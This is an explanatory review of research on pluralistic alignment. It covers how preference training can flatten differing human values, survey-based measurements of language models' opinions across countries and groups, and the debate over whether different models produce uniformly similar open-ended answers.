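# Diverse human preferences and uniform language-model answers: the evidence, and methods for serving people who disagree

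## How models learn preferences, and how people's preferences differ

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, which companies train partly on human choices. People pick the answer they like best from several to the same question, and the training makes the model more likely to give answers like the ones they picked. This works well when people agree on what a good answer is. But they often disagree about questions on bereavement, marriage or elections, and the disagreement tends to follow religion, politics and upbringing. Yet models from different companies tend to give similar answers. *Pluralistic alignment* means trying to design AI systems that take account of differing human values instead of one average.

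### From predicting text to learning preferences

Training begins with a *base model*, which learns from an enormous collection of text to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. To write, the program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how random each draw is. If the model gives token i a raw score z_i, the chance of drawing that token is proportional to exp(z_i/τ). Between two tokens whose scores differ by 2, the program picks the higher-scoring one about 88% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 98% at 0.5, and almost always near zero. *Temperature sampling* means producing each answer this way, independently of the others.

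Base models make poor assistants. Given a question, a base model may continue with more questions, because many documents contain lists of questions. Sorensen's doctoral dissertation, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (2025), found that base models were better than instruction-trained ones at matching a varied spread of answers, but poor at following instructions. Companies therefore add *post-training*, the later stages that make the model an assistant. These usually include *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers, followed by training on preferences.

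To build a *preference dataset*, researchers collect prompts (the messages that users send), have one or more models write several answers to each, and ask a person to choose among them. These answers, typically four at most, form the *candidate set*, as Zhang, Milli and colleagues note in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026). For most datasets, researchers generate the answers by temperature sampling.

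In the classic version of the method, the choices then train a *reward model*, which reads an answer and gives it a score, r. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If the scores are equal, the probability of choosing A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A leads by one point and 95% if A leads by three. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula does not account for who is choosing. If 70 out of 100 people pick A, the best-fitting gap is log(70/30), about 0.85, whether the people hold firm and opposite views (*heterogeneous preferences*) or all of them waver (random error).

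Once the reward model exists, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training shifts the language model towards whatever scores well. The whole procedure is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, object that it assumes a model should fit the "average" preference and so treats human variation as noise. Experiments on preference data also use some shorter routes:

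- SFT on preference data trains the model to imitate the chosen answers and ignores the rejected ones.
- *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) does without a separate reward model and directly raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.
- *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) has the model write a group of answers to one prompt, scores them all, and reinforces those that beat the group's average.

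### A preference that no choice can reveal

All of these methods learn from comparisons between the answers in a candidate set. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that affirms their faith and wishes them strength from it, while others would prefer a secular reply, such as one saying that healing takes time. If the model never offers the spiritual reply, people's choices can't show that some of them want it.

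Even if a model occasionally gives spiritual replies, annotators (the people who choose between replies) will rarely see one. Suppose that 2% of a model's replies to this message are spiritual. Four independent draws will then include at least one spiritual reply about 8% of the time (1 − 0.98⁴). In the other 92% of cases, a devout annotator has to choose among secular replies, and the dataset records a preference about length or warmth. Recruiting more religious annotators would not change the 8%. A huge dataset would still include some comparisons with spiritual replies, but they would be a small fraction of the total.

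Pollsters have long known that the options on a questionnaire shape the opinions it records, and Zhang and colleagues argue that researchers who train models have largely overlooked this. They think models know how to write other kinds of reply but don't do so by default, so they propose *negatively correlated sampling*, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

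### Two axes of human values

People differ on more than faith, and a researcher who wants to know whether a candidate set covers their differences needs a list of them. The most common choice comes from the World Values Survey, a network of social scientists that has interviewed national samples since 1981. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found that many of the answers are correlated and that two axes summarise much of the pattern. These axes explain more than 70% of the variation between countries on key questions, according to *Values Change the World*, a World Values Survey brochure with data up to 2007.

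The *traditional versus secular-rational* axis concerns religion and authority. *Inglehart's values* lists the survey items behind it, including how important God is in respondents' lives, whether abortion can be justified, how proud they are of their nationality, and whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. Someone at the traditional end who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with their father may hope for advice on showing respect and keeping the family together. Someone at the secular-rational end may want to know who has the better argument, with no special weight given to his authority as a father.

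The *survival versus self-expression* axis runs from an emphasis on economic and physical security to an emphasis on autonomy and quality of life. People near the survival end think hard work is the most important thing to teach a child, while people near the self-expression end favour imagination and tolerance. The two groups would also disagree about whether to take a secure job or one they would enjoy.

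The axes describe societies, but Zhang and colleagues also used them to describe individuals, in a survey that asked people in five countries to choose between replies to everyday chatbot prompts. The axes accounted for little of the difference between the countries but much of the difference among people within each one. What Indians or Americans want in general is therefore a poor guide to what a particular Indian or American wants. The team grants that two axes leave out much of what people value, but its argument relies only on the claim that a preference dataset that cannot capture even these very broad differences will hardly capture finer ones.

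The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes the drift of richer, better-educated populations towards secular and self-expression values as an "emancipatory moral progression". Many people with traditional values would dispute the word "progression". The map's axes can still be used to describe where people stand, without taking a view on which way they should move.

### Algorithmic monoculture

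The sameness of models' answers is called *algorithmic monoculture*, a term from research on hiring and lending. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, used it for a state in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The comparison is with farming, where a single pathogen can destroy a region that grows a single crop. The paper shows that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even without a comparable shock.

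In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own fallible judgement or a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, they share the same ranking and its errors, and the second firm takes the next name on that list. If the second firm used its own judgement, it would assess the remaining candidates independently. Under two conditions on the errors in the rankings, Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that however good the firms' own judgement is, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm would rationally adopt but that leaves the two firms worse off than if neither had adopted it.

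Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, widened the term to cover systems that are merely similar, for instance because they share training data. They also shifted the focus from firms to applicants, asking how often the same person fails with every decision-maker. Their measure divides the observed rate of such failures by the rate expected by chance. If two employers each reject half of all applicants independently, a quarter of the applicants get two rejections. If both use the same screening program with the same criteria, half of them do, and the measure is 2. In their experiments, sharing training data tended to raise the measure. Building on the same underlying model raised it only sometimes, depending on how developers adapted that model to the task. Researchers therefore have to measure whether systems fail the same people, rather than infer it from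 shared components.

For chatbots, Zhang and colleagues use "monoculture" more broadly still, to mean that many models produce the same outcomes, whether or not they share an algorithm. Not all the objections to monoculture in hiring apply to this sense, because a chatbot rejects nobody and a dissatisfied user can try another. The closest equivalent to an applicant rejected by every employer is a mourner who tries several assistants and gets the same secular condolences from each. The objections are also disputed in hiring itself. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that monoculture raises the risk of the same people being rejected everywhere, and finds the objection that a single algorithm wastes information more convincing.

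*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) defines a related term, *generative monoculture*, as a model's output being much less varied than the training data available for the task. A single model can show this, and several models could closely resemble each other without showing it, if each faithfully reproduced the variety in its training data.

### Wording, ideas and values

Whether two answers are "the same" depends on what one compares. Two replies to the mourner, "healing takes time" and "grief keeps its own timetable", make the same point in different words. "Join a support group" and "try keeping a diary" are different ideas, but a secular counsellor could suggest either, so offering both doesn't help a reader who wanted a prayer. "Find comfort in your friends" and "find comfort in your faith" differ by only one word, but that difference matters to a religious reader.

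A count of shared words would therefore badly misjudge the last pair, and a count of distinct suggestions would overstate the difference between the support group and the diary. A similar problem arises in research on programming. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) argues that AI tools can standardise the conventions programmers follow while their strategies for solving the problem stay varied, and that earlier work often took surface similarity as evidence that people were thinking alike. The paper predicts that the balance will depend on context, so the finding does not settle how chatbots behave on personal or political questions.

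A model's answers can also differ in wording while expressing the same values. When Zhang and colleagues sampled models at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, the range of values expressed in the answers did not rise steadily with temperature. Temperature affects the choice of the next token, and a model can reword secular advice in many ways without mentioning God.

### Three ways to answer people who disagree

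Even when every view is available, someone has to decide what the model should do with them. Sorensen and colleagues defined three possible aims. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of the field, applies all three to the question of whether a city should expand car-free streets.

*Overton pluralism* means giving one answer that presents the range of views people support. The name comes from the "Overton window", political scientists' term for the ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. Here the model would set out the case for expanding the scheme broadly, for expanding it with exemptions, and for keeping current access. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population agree with it. Somebody has to decide which answers qualify,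 and a poor decision produces false balance, in which a fringe position is presented as equal to a well-supported one.

*Steerable pluralism* means answering faithfully from a specified perspective. A model told to put access for people with limited mobility first would reason from that priority throughout its answer. This approach helps the mourner who mentions her church more than the one who doesn't think to mention it. A perspective as broad as "a Catholic" or "a Brazilian" can also lead the model to produce a caricature.

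*Distributional pluralism* means giving each answer as often as a stated population gives it. If half the residents want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change (Wu and Bodhwani's invented figures), the model should give those answers in those proportions. A researcher needs this to simulate an opinion poll. It would be an odd way to give advice, since each user would see only one answer, chosen by chance.

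A model also has to match the right population. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, in which 80% and 20% of people choose option A. A model that reverses these percentages, answering A 20% of the time for the first group and 80% for the second, still answers A half the time overall, so it matches the combined population while misrepresenting both groups. Sorensen and colleagues leave open who the target population should be for a general-purpose chatbot with users all over the world.

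## Putting opinion surveys to language models

Researchers can use opinion polls to check whether a model's answers vary as much as people's do. Pollsters have already written the questions and collected thousands of human answers, so researchers can put the same questions to a model and compare the results. The method is cheap and gives exact numbers, but critics doubt that the numbers mean much, and some of their objections are correct.

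### How a model takes a survey

The researcher gives the model a question with lettered options and the start of a reply that stops just before the letter, then reads the model's probabilities for the next token. Suppose the model gives 60% to "A", 15% to "B", 5% to "C" and the remaining 20% to tokens that aren't options. The researcher discards the 20% and rescales the rest, which gives 75%, 19% and 6%. The researcher can also get such figures by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. The human figures are the shares of respondents who chose each option.

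The two sets of percentages measure different things. If 75% of the public choose A, three people in four hold that view, whereas a model's 75% is how often one program would give that answer.

What a survey measures also depends on the instructions in the prompt. If the prompt contains only the question, the researcher sees the model's default answers. Adding "answer as a Democrat" tests whether the model can take on a perspective. Asking what the average Brazilian would say tests what the model has learned about Brazil, and a model could do well on that even if its default answers didn't resemble those of anyone in Brazil.

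### Measuring the gap

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, compared models with populations using the Jensen–Shannon distance. To calculate it, take the population's share p_i and the model's share q_i for each option i, and find the midpoint, m_i = (p_i + q_i)/2. Then measure how far each side lies from the midpoint:

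distance = √( ½ Σ p_i log₂(p_i/m_i) + ½ Σ q_i log₂(q_i/m_i) )

With logarithms to base 2, the distance is 0 if the percentages are identical and 1 if the two sides have no answer in common. Durmus and colleagues subtracted this distance from 1, so that a higher number means greater similarity, then averaged the result over all the questions.

Suppose a poll asks how much social media harms teenagers, and 50% of people choose "a lot", 30% "a little" and 20% "not at all". If a model always answers "a lot", the midpoints are 75%, 15% and 10%. The first sum is about 0.208 and the second about 0.415. Their average is 0.311, so the distance is √0.311, or 0.56, and the similarity is 0.44. A model that answers 30%, 30% and 40% gets the most popular answer wrong, yet its similarity is 0.79. The score depends much more on whether a model divides its answers roughly as the public does than on whether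 it picks the most popular answer.

The Jensen–Shannon measure also ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a population chose "a lot", a model that always answered "a little" would score 0, and so would one that always answered "not at all". *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses the Wasserstein distance, which counts how many steps along the scale the model's answers would have to move to match the population's. Scored this way, those two models would get 0.5 and 0. Compared with the divided public, the model that always says "a lot" would score 0.65, against 0.44 on the Jensen–Shannon measure, so scores from the two studies are not comparable.

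### Two studies from 2023

Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 1,498 questions in 15 Pew Research Center polls of Americans. They compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of the US public and 60 groups within it. Each group's answers were closer to the general public's than any model's were. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

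Models tuned on human feedback often matched people's opinions less closely than base models did. OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.772 for similarity to very conservative Americans and 0.768 for very liberal ones. The later text-davinci-003, tuned on human feedback, scored 0.661 and 0.711, so similarity fell further for conservatives. All the models poorly matched the opinions of people over 65, widowed people and those who often attend religious services.

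Text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on a single option for most questions. Santurkar and colleagues found that these options tended to be the most popular ones among liberals and moderates. For example, the model's answers expressed approval of Joe Biden 99% of the time, which exaggerates his support among Democrats. Comparing only the most popular answers would have made the model look highly representative of Democrats.

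GlobalOpinionQA extended the method to other countries. Durmus and colleagues put 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey to a single Anthropic model. By default, its answers were closest to those of people in the USA, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. On some questions, its answers were far more one-sided than those of any of the populations. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy. The model gave that option a probability of 1.35%.

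When the team asked how someone from a particular country would respond, the model's answers moved towards that country's, but sometimes reflected a stereotype. About 31% of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, roughly the same share as in the USA, and 42% said it is acceptable. The model's answer for a Russian gave 73.9% to "unacceptable" and 0.5% to "acceptable", with the explanation that Russians tend to be conservative about sex. When the team simply asked questions in Russian, the answers stayed closer to American opinion than to Russian.

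*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes both datasets as widely used benchmarks for matching a population's answers. But Santurkar and colleagues offered OpinionQA as a way to find problems, and warned developers not to optimise for it blindly, because a model that matched human opinion perfectly would also reproduce human prejudice.

### Does the questionnaire create the opinions?

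A model may favour a letter regardless of the answer it stands for. If it favours "A", its apparent opinions depend on which answer comes first. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), which put questions from the American Community Survey to models, is the usual reference for this objection. Shuffling the options helps, but a model that responded only to position would then seem to divide its answers evenly, and would look most like whichever population was most evenly split.

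Both 2023 teams repeated their analysis with the answer options in a different order. Santurkar and colleagues reported that their results held, and Durmus and colleagues reported that their main conclusions stayed largely the same. The order of the options alone therefore can't explain the broad patterns, though it could still distort the answer to any one question.

Requiring a model to choose a lettered option can also change its answers. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, studied the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places people on an economic and a social axis. Most earlier studies had forced models to pick one of the test's options. Models gave substantively different answers when they were not forced to choose. Their answers also changed with the method of forcing and with paraphrases of the statements, and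 changed again when the models could reply in their own words.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to plot a model as a point on the compass. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test as a consistent way to compare many models but acknowledges that fixed options lose detail. It cites work by Rozado that found models leaning in the same political direction across different tests. That is some reason to trust the direction, though not the exact position. But agreement between questionnaires can't show how a model will write outside them, a question Santurkar and colleagues also left open. The bereaved user in the earlier example gives the chatbot no options to choose from.

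### Countries that come out too alike

Many studies go further and give a model a score for its "cultural alignment" with a country. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions behind such scores:

- The score reflects the model and not the design of the test.
- Agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others.
- Prompts can reliably make a model represent a particular culture.

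They concluded that survey-based scores have significant limitations and need systematic robustness checks. The 2023 studies had already given reasons to doubt the last two assumptions. On average across traits such as income and ideology, the group closest to text-davinci-003 overall was also the closest on only 57.5% of topics. The model was generally liberal, but its answers on religion were closer to those of conservatives. The Russian example shows how a prompt can lead a model to reproduce a stereotype of a population instead of its actual opinions.

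A much larger study, *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026), bears on the first assumption. More than 25,000 people in 90 societies had rated how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as kissing or reading a newspaper, would be in each of 10 situations. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict each society's average rating. On average, the predictions varied between societies only 43% to 49% as much as the real ratings did.

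The team then tested whether this result depended on the prompt. It asked directly how appropriate the behaviour was, instead of asking for a prediction, and replaced the original scale with one from 0 to 100. The differences between societies remained too small in every combination of model and prompt. Prompting in local languages closed between 22% and 69% of the shortfall, depending on the model. Within a given society, the models' ratings varied more across scenarios than people's did, so the small differences between societies were not simply due to the models avoiding extreme numbers. The human respondents were mostly students, but asking GPT-5 about students specifically hardly improved its predictions.

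The models were also poor at telling which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. The average correlation with the real pattern was between 0.23 and 0.33. They did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more explicitly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour.

When Eriksson and colleagues left out the name of the society, each model's answers closely resembled its own predictions of what Americans would say. They were less close to what Americans had actually said. Ranked by closeness to these default answers, the real American ratings came between 4th and 24th of the 90 societies. The models' default is therefore better described as a prediction of American answers, with some errors, than as American norms.

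*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found the same bunching on six broad cultural dimensions, with the models' profiles for all countries close together and near the middle of almost every scale. This makes country rankings easy to misread, because a model that gives a middling answer for every country will seem well aligned with any country that is in the middle.

### Too little variety, and the same mistakes

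Models also understate the differences between people in one country. Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Expressing Social Emotions*, started from an earlier study in which 598 people in the USA, Mexico and Chile rated 12 emotions in four everyday situations on a scale from 1 to 6. The team told six models to answer as a member of one of these groups and ran each prompt 190 times.

To measure variety, they calculated the effective number of response categories, exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i), where p_i is the share of answers at point i on the scale. This number is 1 for someone who always answers 4, 2 for someone whose answers are split evenly between 4 and 5, and 6 for someone who uses all six points equally often.

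| Effective response categories | USA | Mexico | Chile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models (average of six) | 2.79 | 3.30 | 3.23 |
| People | 4.94 | 5.26 | 5.26 |

The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the human figures come from hundreds of different people, while the model figures come from repeatedly sampling one thinly described persona. A single person asked the same question 190 times would also repeat herself. The gap shows that repeating a prompt is no substitute for interviewing a population, but more detailed and varied personas might narrow it. Raising the temperature did not significantly change how varied most models' answers were. Qwen's answers became more varied but matched the human pattern less well.

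The models' ratings also correlated more strongly with one another (0.72 on average) than with people's ratings (0.47). Accurate models would agree with each other too, so a shared mistake is stronger evidence of monoculture. Americans in the human study expressed emotions that assert the self, such as pride, more strongly than emotions that bring people together, such as friendly feelings. All six models reversed this pattern. The six included DeepSeek, Mistral and Gemini, so the error is not limited to one company or country.

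The team also tested whether the rating format caused the errors by making the models choose between two emotions or two cultures. Only Gemini corrected the mistake about Americans. The models' answers about overall expressiveness depended much more on the format. In the human study, Latin Americans were more expressive overall. Only Mistral and Qwen reproduced this when the models gave ratings. When the models had to choose, those two got it wrong and the other four got it right, although Phi did so only narrowly. Bhattacharyya and colleagues' results give Röttger and colleagues' objection some support, but also show that it doesn't invalidate every finding.

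### Matching the majority but missing the argument

A model can pick a country's most common answer without reflecting how contested that answer is. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the UK and the USA about 63 situations in which a local custom conflicts with a personal preference, such as a guest wanting to keep her shoes on in a home where people take them off. Participants said what they would do themselves and what would be socially appropriate. They disagreed most about situations set in their own country, so a single "correct" answer for each country would hide the most disagreement among the people who know its culture best.

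Borah and colleagues found that models could often match the majority's choice. They then checked whether a model's answers varied more across personas in the situations that divided people, and the best correlation was only 0.24. Telling a model the participant's country, age and gender improved some models' results and worsened others'. The two-option format ruled out compromises such as asking the host for slippers. Five of the six models in this comparison were small (4 to 8 billion parameters), so the result is weak evidence about the largest models, but it fits what Durmus and colleagues and Bhattacharyya and colleagues found with other questions.

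The claim that models' answers vary too little has withstood criticism best. It has held for models from several companies, and when researchers shuffled the answer options or changed the wording or scale. The evidence gives some support for a consistent political lean, but not for a precise position on a political compass. Claims that a model "has" a particular country's values are the weakest, because the results depend on the topic and on how the researcher asks.

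### From survey answers to training data

The human answers can also be used without having a model fill in the questionnaire. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, turned them into a preference dataset. They took 100 people from each of 20 countries in the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart. A language model used each person's survey answers to invent everyday dilemmas, each with one reply the person would probably prefer and one they probably wouldn't. This produced about 500,000 comparisons.

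The conversion kept much of the original information. A simple classifier correctly identified which of five countries people came from 89% of the time using their survey answers and 78% of the time using the invented replies. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

The team then used DPO to train a separate version of a small Llama model for each of the five countries, and tested these versions on 900 open-ended dilemmas. A language model scored the replies against national profiles from a different survey. Training on PLURAL reduced the error by up to 27.7% compared with strong alternatives. A total of 176 evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan also judged the PLURAL-trained models' replies more representative of their country's values.

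These tests avoid forced choice, but the human test was lenient. Agarwal and colleagues used 36 prompts on which the two models' automatic scores differed most, and asked people which reply was more typical of values commonly held in the country. A stereotyped reply could do well on that question. The training also pooled each country's hundred people, ignoring who preferred what, so a model may still average out the disagreements that the dataset preserves.

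## Comparing what different models write to the same prompt

Most people who use a chatbot ask it open-ended questions rather than multiple-choice ones. A request for a poem, a business idea or advice about a quarrel has many acceptable answers. To test whether models give similar answers anyway, researchers send one prompt to many models, collect dozens of answers from each and measure how alike the answers are. This similarity is hard to measure, and in September 2026 a reanalysis disputed the evidence of the most prominent study.

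### Similarity as an angle

The usual tool is an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers (a vector). Texts with related meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose three answers had vectors of only two numbers each: (3, 1), (2, 2) and (−1, 3). The cosine is 0.89 for (3, 1) and (2, 2), 0.45 for (2, 2) and (−1, 3), and 0 for (3, 1) and (−1, 3), so the average over all pairs is 0.45. Fifty answers from one model make 1,225 pairs. To compare two models with fifty answers each, researchers average over the 2,500 pairs with one answer from each model.

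Cosine similarity depends on topic, language and tone as well as ideas. Two complaints about the same restaurant may score high even if one is about the soup and the other about the waiter. A score of 0.8 therefore means little without knowing how high answers with different ideas score.

### The Artificial Hivemind

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, built a dataset called Infinity-Chat from real prompts in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They used GPT-4o to pick out 26,070 prompts that have no single right answer, and used 100 of these for their main tests. People checked a sample of 100 prompts, and a majority of the checkers judged 89 of them open-ended.

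The team tested more than 70 models and described 25 in detail. Each model answered each prompt 50 times at a temperature of 1. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to one prompt was above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, and their average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from companies in different countries, averaged 0.81 and used several identical phrases to advertise an iPhone case. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page, which is less surprising because they belong to the same family.

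Jiang and colleagues also pooled all 1,250 answers to each prompt and picked out the 50 most alike. On average, those 50 came from about eight models, whereas they would all have come from one if every model had its own way of answering.

The team's best-known example is the prompt "Write a metaphor about time". When plotted, the answers from 25 models formed two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

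The study also collected 31,250 human judgements, with 25 people rating each answer or comparing each pair of answers. These raters often disagreed about which answer was better. Reward models and model judges matched the average human rating less closely for answers that people rated about equally and for answers that divided them. Jiang and colleagues worry that a reward model that favours one of two equally good answers will train other models to give only that one.

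The drop for equally rated answers is partly arithmetic, because two sets of scores correlate less when one barely varies. The average is also a questionable target for answers that divide people. If half the raters give an answer 5 and the other half give it 1, the average is 3, a score that no rater gave.

### Two clusters or one?

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed answers from 43 models that Jiang's team had shared. They also collected new answers from 15 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models.

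A two-dimensional plot reduces each vector to two numbers. In the new data, those two numbers kept only 25% to 41% of the variation, so separate groups can easily look like one on a plot. Three clustering methods applied to the fuller vectors all found more than two groups, but the counts ranged from 4 to 52, so the exact number is unreliable.

Schaeffer and colleagues then had a language model read each answer and record what it compared time to. Of the 750 new answers, 80.5% used a river, 18.4% a sculptor, 16.4% a pickpocket and 13.6% a weaver, and many rarer comparisons also appeared. The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors. In the original team's data, 90.2% used a river, 4.5% a thief and 3.3% weaving.

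The description of two clusters is therefore wrong, but correcting it hardly makes the models look more original. Much of the long tail comes from five models that tended to offer several metaphors to choose from. Among the 617 answers that settled on one metaphor, the river's share rose to 85.1%. The effective number of metaphors, calculated like the effective number of response categories in the study of emotions, fell from 6.2 to 1.9, slightly below the 2 that two equally common metaphors would give.

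The example is also favourable to the hivemind claim. Schaeffer and colleagues tried eleven other topics, including love, food and the Internet, and answers about time were among the least varied.

### How similar are different ideas?

Jiang and colleagues compared their similarity scores with those of randomly paired answers, which averaged between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues object that almost any sensible answers to the same prompt would score above this baseline. A random pair might combine a blurb for an invented religion with an explanation of what would happen if the air contained twice as much oxygen. Two people's answers to the oxygen question would score far higher, whether or not they agreed.

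The reanalysis therefore used a stricter baseline of paired answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, depending on whether a language model or a clustering algorithm had sorted the answers by idea. So a score above 0.8 doesn't show that two answers share an idea.

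However, 61.2% of the pairs in one of the original experiments had a similarity above 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this remaining effect. They also found an average similarity of 0.805 within their own models, in line with the original result. They conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish an artificial hivemind, but leave open whether one exists.

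Even a varied group of writers will sometimes have the same idea, so some excess over the stricter baseline is bound to appear. Researchers need answers from people to know whether models do this unusually often, and the original study didn't collect any. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so models that do it constantly may be faithfully copying a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to gather human answers to three prompts, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, and left them out.

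The finding that the 50 most similar answers came from eight models also needs a baseline. That number would be about 22 if the models were indistinguishable and one if each were completely distinctive. No one has measured it for 25 different people.

Jiang's team does not appear to have published a direct reply. In its paper, the team acknowledges that the contrast between river and weaver may oversimplify, and that embeddings may miss some of the variation in creative answers.

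### Can a better prompt bring out more variety?

Jiang and colleagues argued that developers need to fix the problem in training rather than leave it to users. They had tried min-p, a token-sampling method meant to increase variety, and the answers remained similar. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the failure of one sampling method is no evidence that other methods would fail, and that human ratings had never shown min-p to increase variety. They add that the original study didn't test any change to training.

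They tested changes to the prompt instead. One version told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. Another told it to work out which metaphor most language models would write and then choose a different approach. Across twelve topics and 15 models, each of five new wordings beat the plain prompt in 80% to 92% of the comparisons. The poet prompt raised the effective rank of the pooled answers, an estimate of how many directions they spread over in the embedding space, from 43.7 to 120.2. Longer answers can't explain the gains, because the wording with the largest gain produced the shortest answers.

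The effect on ideas was smaller. Among the answers that a language model could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. The same model failed to classify 39% to 45% of the answers to the strongest rewordings, compared with 20% for the plain prompt. These results therefore show that a prompt can make the most common idea less dominant, but not that it adds many new ideas. The experiment didn't test whether the answers were good.

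Companies could add such instructions without involving users, so the result undermines the argument that only training can help. But when models are asked for originality, their answers can still cluster around a few choices. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 44 models to name an unusual fruit. They named 12 different fruits, up from 4 when the prompt just asked for a fruit, but durian and rambutan accounted for 78% of the answers.

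### Comparisons with human answers

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) supplies some of the missing human evidence. The researchers took 390 prompts in 13 languages from the OpenAssistant dataset, where volunteers had written about three answers to each. They had 23 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) answer each prompt 50 times. Besides cosine similarity, they measured the number of different four-character sequences that two answers shared, divided by the number found in either answer, which requires no embedding model.

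| Answers to the same prompt | Cosine similarity | Shared character sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.657 | 0.133 |
| Two different models | 0.750 | not reported |
| The same model twice | 0.857 | 0.275 |

The human score of 0.657 supports the main objection in the reanalysis, because people with nothing in common except the prompt still showed most of the similarity that had looked alarming. But 245 of the 253 pairs of models were more alike than the human writers were. The other eight pairs all involved very small models that wrote incoherent text outside English.

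Unsurprisingly, one model repeats itself more than several people repeat one another. Davey and colleagues defend this comparison by arguing that a person hears from many people but usually consults one model. Comparing different models with different people is fairer, and it shrinks the gap in similarity from 0.200 to 0.093. In Basque, this second comparison reverses the gap, with the human answers more alike than the models' answers.

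Part of the smaller gap may come from a shared style. The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones. Cutting every answer to 500 characters barely changed the gap when the team compared a model with itself, but the team didn't repeat that check when comparing different models. It also didn't test any proprietary models. The same-model gap was larger in languages that a model translated into well, although the study can't show that greater competence causes the sameness.

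Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave standardised creativity tests to people and to a broad set of models, and found that the models' answers were much more similar to one another than people's were. The difference remained after they controlled for the structure of the answers, so formatting alone is unlikely to explain it. A writer who switches between models to find fresh ideas may therefore gain less than expected.

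### One word at a time

Parikh asked models for one-word answers, which can be checked for exact matches without using embeddings or accounting for style. He tested 44 models in July 2026 and had extended the panel to 105 by October. The prompts covered 96 categories, with wording such as "Name a tree", and each model answered each prompt up to eight times.

*Oak* made up 95% of the trees models named, and *hammer* made up 95% of the tools. In 28 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total. When asked simply to pick a word, models chose *serendipity* 46% of the time. The one-word limit didn't create the pattern for trees, since *oak* was just as dominant when models could reply at any length. Models also weren't simply picking the most common word, since the top answer was the most frequent in English of the answers they gave in only 14 of the 96 categories.

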